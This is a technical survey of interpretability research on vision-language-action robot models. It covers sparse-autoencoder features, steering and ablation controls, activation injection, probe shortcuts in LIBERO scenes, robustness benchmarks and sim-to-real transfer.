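An SAE's features are numbers without names. To interpret a feature in a language model, researchers can read the passages that activate it most strongly. In a robot, they can look for events, such as a grasp, that occur whenever the feature switches on. With a simulator's record, this could be as simple as comparing the feature's strength over time with the label `grasped(bowl)`.

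In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) matched features to events by eye, using camera images from recorded episodes. One feature in π0.5, F1129, activates when the robot grasps an object and again when it puts the object down. It activates twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. F1902 is active while the robot carries the object, and F128 is active when the gripper is above an object before a grasp.

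Jin and colleagues automated the search with a program that finds moments when the gripper changes direction or speed, groups similar moments within each task, and keeps groups that occur in at least half of the rollouts. The program then scores every feature by how well its activity around these moments matches a brief pulse, a step up or a step down.

A shortened version of the score for a step up covers two time steps before the event, the event itself and two time steps after it. The template is (−1, −1, 1, 1, 1). Subtracting its mean and scaling it to length 1 gives about (−0.55, −0.55, 0.37, 0.37, 0.37). A feature with strengths (0, 0, 2, 2, 2) scores 2.2. A feature with strengths (5, 5, 5, 5, 5) is more active throughout but scores 0, because its strength doesn't change at the event.

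The method misses events that don't change the gripper's path, such as an object slipping from its grasp. In LIBERO, the simulator's records of contact and object position would show these events, but Jin and colleagues leave labels based on these records to future work.

### Memorised episodes and general features

Swann and colleagues inspected 120 randomly chosen features from π0.5 and OpenVLA and found a recognisable pattern in 95. But many of these features were specific to a particular episode or scene. They were active through much of one training demonstration, or a few similar ones, and rarely elsewhere. Swann and colleagues call such features "memorised", and use "general" for features that respond to the same kind of event across many tasks.

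To sort thousands of features, they labelled 30 by hand for each dataset and fitted a formula to four statistics. For LIBERO it is

*P*(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89*n* + 1.80*c* + 0.52*m* − 0.36*r*)

where *n* is how many times the feature switches on per episode in which it appears, *c* the share of episodes in which it appears, *m* its average peak strength, and *r* the share of the episode that each activation lasts.

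| Model and data | Features classified | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

The π0.5 figures are for PaliGemma. DROID is a large collection of demonstrations on physical robots in many places, and Swann and colleagues conclude that more varied training data produces more general features.

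The percentages depend heavily on the formula. A feature that switched on once in every LIBERO episode, briefly and weakly, would have *n* = 1 and *c* = 1, so its probability of being general would be about σ(−0.51), or 0.38, and it would count as memorised. Swann and colleagues give a real example, a feature that marks the robot's starting pose in 73% of episodes regardless of task or scene, and acknowledge that they probably undercount general features.

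The comparison between datasets has a related weakness because the formula changes. The DROID formula starts from −1.78 and gives *n* a weight of 0.74 and *c* a weight of 2.36. With these values, the same once-per-episode feature would have a probability of about 0.79 and count as general. Some of the gap between 97.4% and 89.2% could therefore come from the change of formula. Applying both formulas to both sets of features would show how much.

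Swann and colleagues then steered π0.5 with two general features, adding each feature's direction at every step from the tenth onwards. With F128, the pre-grasp feature, the robot moved above the object and hovered there without picking it up. With F1902, the carrying feature, it skipped the grasp and went straight to where the object belonged, in one case pushing a basket out of the way. Each feature had the same effect in three tasks. These results are persuasive because the behaviours fit the features' names and are so specific that merely disrupting the network would be unlikely to produce them.

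Many other features with clear patterns had weak or unpredictable effects when Swann and colleagues steered with them. Steering with memorised features sometimes pushed the arm in a fixed direction and sometimes seemed to replay a memorised movement.

An intervention can also have no effect because the model doesn't use the output of the layer being changed. Random directions added at PaliGemma's last layer had no effect on the robot. Jin and colleagues explain that π0.5 discards that layer's output, and the action expert reads only from earlier points in PaliGemma. A concept decoded from the last layer's output is therefore encoded there but can't affect the robot, whatever its direction.

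### Removing features ranked by events

Jin and colleagues tested whether their event scores pick out features that matter. To edit a feature without the damage caused by full reconstruction, they changed only that feature's contribution:

*h*′ = *h* + (α − 1) *z*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

An α of 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 2 doubles it. They removed the top-ranked features one at a time and averaged the success rates over four groups of LIBERO tasks. For comparison, they also removed features with the highest average strength and features drawn at random from those that are ever active.

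| Location | No edit | Top event features | Strongest features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 PaliGemma, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

The OpenVLA result is the best evidence for the event scores. Removing a feature that changes at events lowered success by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 4.5 for features that were simply strong. In PaliGemma, removing any single feature made little difference, but removing 16 random active features at once from its earliest layer lowered success much more, for example from 98% to 8% on LIBERO-Goal. Information spread over many features would produce this pattern.

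Removing almost any strong feature from the action expert reduced success to near zero, whether or not the feature was linked to events, so this result does not help identify what the features do.

The event features don't appear to be specific to particular tasks either. Jin and colleagues picked features that responded to an event in one task, then suppressed them in that task and in a different one. OpenVLA's success fell by 17.8 points in the original task and 17.3 in the other, so these features may take part in reaching or grasping in general. When the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start, at most two of the top five features matched, so a feature's number and exact direction depend partly on the training run.

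### Random directions and gradual doses

Like the random units in the iSEE study, the random features in the table above are a lenient control. If each feature's direction has length 1, removing a feature with strength 4 shifts the activations by 4, while removing a random feature with strength 0.2 shifts them by only 0.2.

To correct for this, Jin and colleagues matched the size of the change. They reduced one event feature in each task to 60% of its strength, measured how far that moved the activations at every step, and then moved the activations equally far in other directions. The table shows the results for the last layer of π0.5's action expert, with 200 rollouts per condition.

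| Direction of the change | Success |
|---|---|
| No change | 99.0% |
| SAE feature | 77.0% |
| Principal component (a direction in which the activations vary widely) | 79.5% |
| Random direction | 89.0% |
| Average during events minus average at other times | 90.5% |

The random direction lowered performance by 10 points and the SAE feature by 22, so nearly half of the feature's apparent effect might come from disturbing the network by that amount in any direction. The principal component did almost as much damage as the SAE feature, and their confidence intervals overlap. Finding it doesn't require training an SAE. Moving the activations along the difference between averages (last row) did no more harm than moving them randomly, even though that difference is an obvious direction for a probe to use to detect events.

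None of these changes, including the one to the SAE feature, had a clear effect on OpenVLA. The 19-point drop came from removing features completely, and Jin and colleagues did not run size-matched controls for complete removal. Removing OpenVLA's strongest features did much less damage than removing its event features, so size is unlikely to explain the whole drop, though it still could.

A dose-response curve, which records behaviour at several strengths, helps to separate control from damage. Jin and colleagues measured how high π0.5 lifted a bowl as they scaled one feature of the action expert, using the same 30 starting positions each time:

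| Feature strength | Change in maximum lift | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14.1 cm | 0 of 30 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 1 (normal) | 0 | 30 of 30 |
| 1.5 | +0.9 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 2 | +0.6 cm | 30 of 30 |

The feature seems to have a much more modest influence on lifting than the first and third rows alone would suggest. At zero strength the robot failed at the whole task, which is enough to explain why it didn't lift the bowl. The rise at 1.5 is small but seems real, because amplifying a random feature by the same factor lowered the lift by about 1.3 cm. The effect stops growing at 2, so the feature doesn't simply control height.

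In another experiment, the increases were larger, at 6.1 and 7.2 cm on two tasks, and every rollout at that strength still succeeded. But the feature that produced the 6.1 cm increase came from the random group. Features that alter a movement may be common in the action expert. If so, finding one is weak evidence that the selection method works.

The curve for success is much steeper. On longer tasks, success went from near zero to normal over a narrow range of strengths, so a researcher who tries only a few strengths could easily see no effect at one and total failure at the next.

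The effect of suppressing a feature also depends on timing. Otherwise successful runs still succeeded 16.7% of the time when a feature was suppressed throughout the rollout, and 71.1% of the time when it was suppressed only for the last 30 steps before the task was normally finished. Errors from a constant change can accumulate until the robot is in a position it never encountered in training, and its later failure may then have little to do with the feature's original role.

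Cruder interventions are even less specific. Grant and colleagues set all the activations of one layer in X-VLA to zero and found that success fell to zero for each of its 24 layers. This shows only that the network needs all its layers. It doesn't support their claim that the visual pathway dominates, because zeroing a layer removes the instruction and everything else the layer carries, as well as visual information.

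### Copying activations from one episode to another

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations in one run with those from another. Wijmans and colleagues did something similar when they transplanted a memory between navigation agents. Grant and colleagues applied patching to whole robot episodes, a procedure they call activation injection. They recorded the activations at every step of a successful episode, started a second episode under different conditions, and overwrote its activations at each step with the recorded ones.

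Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction and injected PaliGemma's activations from an episode with the correct instruction. The robot's actions became almost identical to those in the original episode, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, where 1 means the same direction. They take this as evidence that vision dominates language. But PaliGemma processes the instruction together with the images, so the injected activations could have restored the missing instruction. The robot would then recover regardless of which input mattered more. A better test would inject activations from an episode with the right image and no instruction.

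They also injected activations from one task into another. If a VLA stored "pick up the bowl" in a form independent of the scene, copying those activations into a run in a different scene might make the robot pick up a bowl there.

| Model | Pairs of tasks | Success at the new task | Movement closer to the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0% | 99.8% |
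| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | about 50% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0% | 57.0% |

Grant and colleagues report 0% success for all three models in the abstract of a smaller version of the study. In the larger study, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate is about 50%, because it lost 40 points on LIBERO-Goal but did nearly as well as usual on other task groups.

The robots often moved towards where the objects had been in the original scene. Grant and colleagues conclude that VLAs store movements tied to particular coordinates. This may be true, and the high share of memorised features in LIBERO models supports it, but the result has a simpler explanation. The injected activations already contain the results of processing the original image. If they determine the output, the network will largely repeat the original movements, even if it also has an abstract representation of the task. The researchers acknowledge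 that the injected activations may not match the new episode, but argue that the resemblance to the original task is evidence against mere disruption.

ACT, a small model that takes no instructions, produced exactly the same numbers with and without injection. Output that is identical to the last bit suggests that the replaced activations never influenced the action, as with the discarded layer of π0.5. The result may therefore be no evidence for the paper's conclusion that ACT's representations are specific to each task.

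A narrower injection is more informative. Grant and colleagues found 20 dimensions of π0.5's action expert that distinguish four tasks with 71.9% accuracy. They copied only these dimensions from one LIBERO-Goal task into a second. The robot still completed the second task every time in three of the five task pairs and 67% of the time in a fourth. Replacing all 1,024 activations caused complete failure in four of the five. The researchers conclude that the network encodes goals and movements in separate sets of dimensions. However, if those 20 dimensions set the robot's goal, copying them should have made it switch to the first task. It mostly carried on with the second, so the goal appears to be decodable from these dimensions but not controlled by them, at least at this layer.

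### Instructions the robot encodes but may not follow

The most quoted number from the study by Grant and colleagues is 99.3%, the accuracy with which a linear classifier identified, from π0.5's activations, what kind of instruction the robot had received (correct, empty, negated and so on). Yet the robot's success rate hardly depended on the instruction. The abstract of the smaller version of the study describes the language pathway as "read but not used".

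The accuracy itself is unsurprising, because the instruction is an input. The claim about behaviour is more interesting, and it varies a great deal between models and tasks:

| Model and task group | Correct instruction | Empty | Wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 77.4% | 77.0% | 74.2% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Goal | 83.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Object | 100% | 100% | 100% |
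| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-Object | 93% | 70% | 50% |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-Goal | 97% | 0% | 0% |

In LIBERO-Object, the scene usually reveals which object to pick up. In LIBERO-Goal, several tasks share one scene, so the robot needs the instruction. Grant and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to language depends on whether the image already identifies the task. This is a more careful claim than saying the instruction is "read but not used".

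π0.5's results on LIBERO-Goal don't fit this explanation. With ten tasks in a shared scene, a robot that picked one at random would succeed about 10% of the time, which is what OpenVLA-OFT managed. An 80% success rate with no instruction would require some other clue to the task. The paper also gives a second figure for π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal with an empty instruction and no injection, and that figure is 0%. It reports as well that empty instructions reduced the similarity of π0.5's actions to 0.775, so the instruction did affect its movements. The claim that π0.5 ignores language on these tasks should wait until someone resolves the discrepancy.

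In a small independent test, Jin and colleagues gave π0.5 an unrelated instruction that involved no manipulation, and it still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 rollouts. The robot was acting on more than the instruction, but it completed the task far less often than when told to.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, October 2026) looked at the same question with finer changes of wording. Wulff and Cangelosi replaced words with synonyms or broader terms, swapped "left" and "right", named objects missing from the scene, or deleted the instruction. They used recorded demonstrations from LIBERO-10, a group of longer tasks, and measured how far the predicted movement was from the recorded one.

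For each layer of the action expert, they ran the network with the altered instruction but restored that layer's activations from the run with the original one. The effect of the layer is

*E* = error(altered, with the layer restored) − error(altered)

If the altered instruction gives an error of 0.16 and restoring a layer reduces it to 0.12, the effect is −0.04. Restoring a layer that carries nothing relevant to the change should have an effect near zero.

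Changing the instruction to use broader terms or name absent objects had fairly little effect on either π0.5 or GR00T N1.7. Emptying the instruction had more effect, and reversing its directions generally had the most. In GR00T, the effects were concentrated in the early layers, while in π0.5 they appeared in the earliest layers and some later ones.

Grant and colleagues had not tried reversing directions, so π0.5 could ignore the changes they made and still respond to "left" and "right". Wulff and Cangelosi describe the two studies as complementary, since in their view a model can react internally to a change of wording and still recover most of its behaviour from the image. Wulff and Cangelosi ran no rollouts, so they can't show whether the internal reactions would change where the robot puts objects.

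They also tested a shortcut. Patching every layer separately is slow, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of the error:

*E* ≈ (*h*original − *h*altered) · ∇error

The estimate is good when the error changes in a straight line and can fail when it curves. If the error were *h*², with *h* equal to 0 in the altered run and 1 in the original, the gradient at 0 would be 0, so the estimated effect would be 0 when the true effect is 1. For GR00T, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of real patching. For π0.5 the correlation was 0.09, and with reversed directions the two methods often disagreed even about whether restoring a layer raised or lowered the error. A map of π0.5's important layers based on gradients alone would therefore be unreliable.

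A rise in error also doesn't show whether the robot understood a changed instruction. If "the left plate" becomes "the right plate", a robot that understands the instruction should move differently from the recorded demonstration, which will raise its error, but a confused robot's error will rise too. Rollouts in LIBERO could distinguish the two cases, because the simulator records which plate the mug ends up on.

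## Shortcuts and missing concepts in simulated scenes

A probe can predict a label from anything that reliably accompanies it. Even when the simulator's label correctly places the bowl to the left of the plate, the probe may be responding to the task, the time or the position of the robot's arm.

### A bowl that always starts on the left

Suppose a robot has to put a bowl on a plate, and the bowl starts to the left of the plate in every rollout. Each rollout lasts 100 steps. The label left-of(bowl, plate) is 1 until the robot has carried the bowl over the plate, and 0 after that. The last step with a label of 1 is equally likely to be any step from 55 to 65.

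A probe that outputs 1 up to step 60 and 0 afterwards makes an average of 2.7 errors per rollout. It is 97.3% accurate without any information about where the bowl is. A baseline that uses only the step number exposes this shortcut, but splitting the data by rollout doesn't, because the timing is much the same in every rollout.

OpenVLA receives no step number and has no memory, but the arm's position in the image shows how far the movement has progressed. Molinari and colleagues found that OpenVLA's embeddings are more alike the closer together they are in time, and saw hints of a consistent "time direction". A probe could use this pattern to estimate the step number.

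Adding tasks in which the bowl starts on the right may not help, because a probe can detect which task is running and output the side associated with that task.

If the bowl starts on a random side in every rollout, whatever the task, then neither the task nor the step number predicts the side before the robot moves the bowl. A probe that relies on them will be right half the time on these early steps. Over the whole rollout it could still be about 70% accurate, because the bowl always ends up on the plate and the label is then always 0. The researcher should therefore score the early steps separately.

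Bhardwaj and colleagues call a concept weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on data like its training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still predicts it correctly when the inputs that determine the label change. Their example is a probe for the height of the object named in the instruction. If that object was always a red mug in training, the probe may have learned to predict the height of red mugs, and changing the instruction to "pick up the blue bowl" would reveal this.

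Their layer-0 progress probe for π0.5, which hardly responded to a changed instruction, also failed a test of this kind. When they shifted the layer-0 activations to change this probe's output by 0.2, the outputs of probes at later layers did not change. We would expect this result if the probe's direction only correlates with progress, though an edit at one layer can fail for other reasons.

### Robots that depend on the usual scene

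Shortcuts are a particular risk in LIBERO because its test scenes are nearly copies of its training scenes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instruction, objects and goal stay the same, and the starting positions shift too little for a person to notice. They built a version that changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings, and tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on it. Success rates that were above 90% on the standard tasks fell to zero under some of the changes.

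When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still tried to grasp it at its usual location. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position, and π0.5 stopped succeeding at about 0.4 units. With moved objects on the LIBERO-Goal tasks, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 never did.

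The paper is less clear about language. Zhou and colleagues describe a robot that carried on as usual when its instruction was a string of random letters, but they also report severe sensitivity to small changes in wording. These results may come from different models or tasks, so the random-letters example shouldn't be generalised to all VLAs.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models with seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for three of them.

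| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8% | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background texture | 25.3% | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Sensor noise | 19.3% | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% |

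Fei and colleagues call these changes modest. That is debatable for the camera, since some variants double its distance from the scene, but the drops are far too large for harder tasks alone to explain.

Fei and colleagues divided the layout changes into two groups: adding objects to the table and moving the target object. Five models performed slightly worse when objects were added but much worse when the target moved. The researchers conclude that the models had learned where the target usually is. A robot that reaches for a memorised position will also ignore clutter, so ignoring clutter doesn't show that a robot recognises its target.

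The robots relied on their cameras to some extent, since success fell to nearly zero when every image was black. Black images are unfamiliar and might disrupt any network, but a milder test supports the same conclusion. When only the fixed camera was blacked out, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of rollouts.

Newer models avoid the near-total failures of 2025, but their success rates are still 10 to 17 points lower on task variants than on the original tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* is now a benchmark of 10,030 variants. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success on them, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks, and puts π0.5 about 2 points below that 87.8%. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) reached 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on the variants without further training.

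### What these scenes do to a probe's score

A probe for the bowl's position can get an excellent score in LIBERO just by recognising the task. Suppose the bowl's average starting position differs between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 cm, while within a task it varies by only 1 cm. A probe that identifies the task and outputs its average position has

*R*² = 10² / (10² + 1²) = 0.99

The same probe's *R*² is 0 when computed within a single task. Reporting the within-task score would be an easy improvement, but LIBERO's variation is so small that an error of 1 cm would reduce that score to zero.

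LIBERO-Probing has a related limitation because its scenes come from LIBERO's own demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues could re-render the scenes from the moved camera positions in LIBERO-Plus to test whether their depth probes still work when the table is not in its usual place in the image.

Probes could also help explain the failures. When a robot reaches for the spot where the bowl used to be, its activations may not contain the new position, or they may contain it but the later layers don't use it. Suppose the bowl is usually 10 cm from the edge of the table and the researcher moves it to 30 cm. If the probe outputs 29 cm, the activations contain the new position and the problem is in the later layers.

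An output of 11 cm would be ambiguous, because a probe trained only on bowls near 10 cm may itself have learned to output the usual value. To resolve the ambiguity, the researcher has to train the probe on scenes with varied bowl positions.

### Which parts of the image change the action

Segmentation can expose a robot's reliance on the background. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, blur parts of the camera image and measure how much the predicted action changes. They call the result the Interventional Significance Score (ISS). For region *i*, it is

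ISSᵢ = [1 / (*N*(1 − *p*))] Σₖ (1 − *m*ᵢₖ) |*a*ₖ − *a*\*|²

The program makes *N* copies of the image and blurs random regions in each. Each region stays sharp with probability *p*, and *m*ᵢₖ is 1 if region *i* is sharp in copy *k* and 0 if it is blurred. The action is *a*\* for the original image and *a*ₖ for copy *k*. The score for region *i* is roughly the average squared difference between *a*ₖ and *a*\* across the copies where region *i* is blurred.

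Suppose *N* is 10 and *p* is 0.5, and each region is blurred in five copies. If the squared changes in the copies with a blurred bowl are 4, 6, 5, 5 and 5, the bowl's score is their average, 5. If the squared changes for a patch of wall are 1, 6, 2, 5 and 1, its score is 3. The wall may still have no influence, because the copies that blur it also blur other regions, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

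Zhang and colleagues used 100 copies and set *p* to 0.3. They define *p* in their algorithm as the probability of staying sharp but call it the masking probability when discussing the settings, so it is unclear whether a typical copy is 70% or 30% blurred. The calculation takes 5.18 seconds per time step, compared with 0.079 seconds to predict an action normally, so it is too slow to use while the robot is moving.

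To turn the map of scores into one number, they sort the image into three parts:

- the robot's arm and gripper
- the objects and surfaces that the task needs
- everything else, such as walls, reflections and irrelevant objects

The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the share of the most influential regions that are background. If 30 of the top 100 regions are background, the NMR is 0.30.

To make the masks, Zhang and colleagues replayed every recorded episode in RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and saved the three parts for each frame. The outlines are exact, but people have to judge which objects a task needs.

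They then ran π0.5 on 41 RLBench tasks, with 25 trials per task for each of five random seeds. The NMR of the top 10% of regions had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate, so π0.5 tended to succeed less often on tasks where the background had more influence. A straight line through the data accounts for about 59% of the variation in success rate. They tried five cut-offs, and the top 10% gave the strongest correlation.

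This is weaker evidence about generalisation than it may appear. Every data point comes from the same model, so the correlation can't show that NMR predicts which of two models will generalise better. The 41 tasks also include 18 from training, where π0.5 succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 24% on the 23 new tasks. A correlation within the new tasks alone would be a better test. Many tasks also had exactly the same success rate with all five seeds, so the 205 data points aren't fully independent.

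The amount of background could also explain the negative correlation. If background fills 60% of the image, randomly chosen regions will have an NMR of about 0.60. Tasks with small objects may have more background and also be harder, which would produce a negative correlation even if the robot paid no special attention to walls. Dividing the NMR by the background's share of the image would correct for this.

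The paper's other tests used recorded frames, not rollouts. Zhang and colleagues altered the background with texture, warping or blurred patches, then compared the change in the predicted action with the change in the map of scores. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for ISS and 0.49 to 0.64 for maps of the network's attention. ISS had an advantage here because it is calculated from changes in the action.

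NMR can also miss the failure that Zhou and colleagues found. A robot that steers its gripper to a memorised place on the table depends on the arm and the table, which both count as relevant, so its NMR could be close to zero even though it ignores the bowl. A separate score for the target object would reveal this and is easy to calculate from the simulator's masks.

### Variables without a label

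ISS can show that a patch of table matters but not which property of it matters. Researchers can probe for a property only if the simulator records it or records enough to compute it.

The scene files that Fei and colleagues edited contain the direction of the light and a switch for shadows, but no entry for the gap between a bowl and its shadow, which shrinks as the bowl comes down towards the table. A robot could use this gap to judge the bowl's height. A probe for height would then succeed, and the researcher would have no reason to suspect that the robot needs the shadow. Running the probe again with shadows off would show this dependence.

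Other variables have an exact value that never changes. LIBERO's simulator records the camera's position, but it is constant in the original scenes, so a probe can't learn to predict it and couldn't have shown that π0 depends on it. Yet moving the camera cut π0's success rate by 78 points.

Simplified physics removes some concepts altogether. *ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022) points out that the scanned buildings of Habitat-Matterport 3D are static. An agent can't push a chair aside there, so it has no reason to learn which obstacles would move, and the simulator has no label for whether an obstacle would move. A simulator that treats every object as rigid has no value for how far a sponge has been squeezed.

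Testing only with clean images can miss another kind of dependence. UniVLA, another model that Fei and colleagues tested, succeeded in 95.2% of rollouts with clean images and 25.3% with noise or blur. It must rely on some visual detail that the noise destroys, but no entry in the simulator's record identifies that detail.

People are usually missing too. ProcTHOR builds its houses from a library of household objects, furniture and parts of buildings. An agent trained there may still have activations that respond to people, especially if its image encoder learned from photographs, but rollouts in houses without people can't test this. If a study of such an agent lists no concept for "someone is reaching for the same cup", that isn't evidence that the agent lacks one.

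Researchers can estimate how much their list leaves out by predicting the agent's actions from the labels alone. Suppose the labels together explain 70% of the variation in the gripper's upward speed, while the activations explain 95%. The 25-point gap must come from unlabelled variables or from combinations of labels that the prediction model failed to capture. To find the cause, researchers could compare frames that have the same labels but very different actions. Sparse autoencoders can also suggest candidate variables without a list, although many of the features Swann and colleagues found were specific to memorised episodes.

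### Ten thousand houses with common habits

ProcTHOR addresses the lack of variety by generating houses automatically. It starts from a specification such as "one bedroom, one bathroom, one kitchen and one living room", divides a floor plan into those rooms, and adds doors, lights and objects. It also varies colours, textures and the time of day. Deitke and colleagues generated 10,000 houses in one hour on a workstation with four graphics cards, whereas the hand-made AI2-THOR collection has 120 rooms.

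The variety raised agents' ObjectNav success rate from 18.5% to 31.4% in ten houses that artists had designed for testing. Performance also improved as the number of training houses increased from 10 to 10,000.

However, ProcTHOR's houses are only partly random, because its rules put sofas in living rooms but not in bathrooms, and fridges against walls. It also places some objects in groups, such as a dining table with four chairs or a bed with two pillows. A probe for "a chair is nearby" could therefore succeed by detecting tables, and using 10,000 houses instead of ten would not prevent this. Ai2's larger MolmoSpaces has the same problem if its scenes follow similar patterns.

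These rules make sense for training because real houses follow the same patterns, and an agent should learn them. To test a probe, a researcher can break the rules, for example by adding some rooms with a table but no chairs and others with chairs but no table.

Training on varied scenes can also make a robot less dependent on the usual scene. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on over 20,000 successful rollouts from altered LIBERO scenes. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a changed starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The training and test scenes had the same kinds of alteration, so the gains may not extend to other kinds. Further training also produces a different network, so a researcher who wants to explain the original robot should vary the scenes used for the probe instead of retraining the robot.

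### Pairs of scenes that differ in one fact

A more precise remedy is to make two versions of a scene that differ only in the concept. In a simulator, a researcher can restore a saved state, move the bowl from the left of the plate to the right, and render the image again. The task, the step number and the arm's pose stay the same. A probe that relies only on these gives the same output for both versions, so it is right about one of them and scores 50%.

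*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) uses 355 controlled image pairs to study how a vision-language model detects hazards on construction sites. The model isn't an embodied agent, but the procedure would work for one. The researchers divided the pairs into five groups, trained a probe on four and tested it on the fifth. They kept both images of a pair in the same group so that the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a scene from training.

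Moving one object often changes more than one fact. In the bowl example, "left of the plate" also means "in the left half of the image". To separate the two, the plate has to move as well. With positions in centimetres from left to right, four scenes are enough:

| Bowl | Plate | Bowl is left of plate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | yes |
| 30 | 20 | no |
| 30 | 40 | yes |
| 50 | 40 | no |

The bowl is at 30 cm in two scenes with opposite labels, so a probe that uses only the bowl's position can classify at most three of the four scenes correctly. A probe that uses only the plate's position can classify two correctly.

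Agents with memory need more care. If a navigation agent saw the bowl on the left ten steps ago and the researcher moves it now, the agent's hidden state will contain the old position while the image shows the new one. The researcher should move the bowl before the rollout starts and make the agent follow the same path in both versions of the scene.

### Layouts kept for testing

If edited pairs are impractical, researchers can train a probe on some layouts and test it on others. Using separate images is not enough, because they may still share backgrounds, lighting and scene structure. *SpaRRTa* (2026), a benchmark that probes image models for spatial relations in synthetic scenes, acknowledges this possibility for its training and test images, which come from the same environment.

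In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*, Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test on image encoders they had trained to predict how a scene would change. For each task, they calculated the target object's average position and the median distance from that position. They trained linear probes on clips where the object was closer than the median distance, then tested them on clips from other episodes where it was farther away.

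Two encoders trained on the same prediction target gave different results on the test. One made its predictions at each image patch, and a probe on its activations predicted the robot's next actions in the outlying layouts with an *R*² of 0.612. The other made its predictions through a set of extra tokens, and the probe on its image activations gave no reliable result in those layouts.

Probes for the object's identity did worse in the outlying layouts with every encoder, possibly because each task has its own target in its own usual place and the probes had partly relied on an object's location to identify it. Kim and colleagues point out that the encoders had already trained on the outlying positions. The test therefore shows whether a probe's weights carry over to a new layout, but not whether a network can represent a layout it has never encountered.

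## Whether findings hold on real robots

Most of the probes and interventions described so far ran in simulators. A physical robot has a real camera and real motors, and the resulting differences in appearance, physics and behaviour make up the sim-to-real gap. When researchers say that a finding "transfers" across this gap, they can mean any of three things:

- the policy still completes its tasks
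- the same probe, with the same weights, still decodes the concept
- the same intervention still has the same effect on behaviour

### Three claims that come apart

Suppose a network has two activations, *h*₁ and *h*₂. A probe reads the distance to a mug from *h*₁, and the robot's speed is 2*h*₂. If the real camera's colours add 3 to *h*₁ at every step, the robot moves as it did in the simulator, but the probe's output is wrong by 3. If they add 3 to *h*₂ instead, the probe is still correct, but the robot moves 6 units too fast and probably knocks the mug over. An intervention on *h*₂ would still transfer in this second case, because adding 1 to *h*₂ raises the speed by 2 both in the simulator and on the robot.

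An intervention can also be the only one of the three to fail. Suppose the speed is now the larger of the two activations, which are (3, 1) in the simulator. Subtracting 1 from *h*₁ lowers the speed from 3 to 2. On the robot the activations are (3, 3), so the speed is still 3 and the probe on *h*₁ still gives the right answer. But subtracting 1 from *h*₁ no longer changes the speed, because *h*₂ is still 3.

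Each claim therefore needs its own experiment. To test the claim about the policy, researchers can run the same tasks from the same starting positions in simulation and on the real robot, then compare success rates.

Researchers can train the probe in the simulator, freeze it, run it on activations recorded from the robot, and score it against labels measured in the room. It also helps to train a second probe on the robot's activations. If the second probe works and the first doesn't, the network still encodes the concept but in a different form. If both fail, the concept may be missing or the labels may be poor.

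To test whether an intervention also works on a real robot, researchers can choose a direction and a strength in the simulator, apply both unchanged to the robot, and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size.

### Object navigation in six homes

The policy question has been studied the longest. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) ran three ObjectNav systems on a wheeled robot in six homes, with 60 rollouts per system. Two of the systems turn camera images into a top-down map of labelled objects before deciding where to go. One of these explores with a learned policy, and it succeeded in 81% of simulated rollouts and 90% of real ones. The other heads for the nearest unexplored area, and it succeeded in 78% of simulated rollouts and 80% of real ones.

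The third system is an end-to-end network with a GRU, like the agents in the iSEE study. Its success rate in the real homes was 23%. Gervet and colleagues compare this with 77% in simulation, but in their results for four versions of the network, the 77% belongs to a version that they didn't test in all six homes. The version they tested in all six scored 48% in simulation, so its success rate fell by 25 points, not 54.

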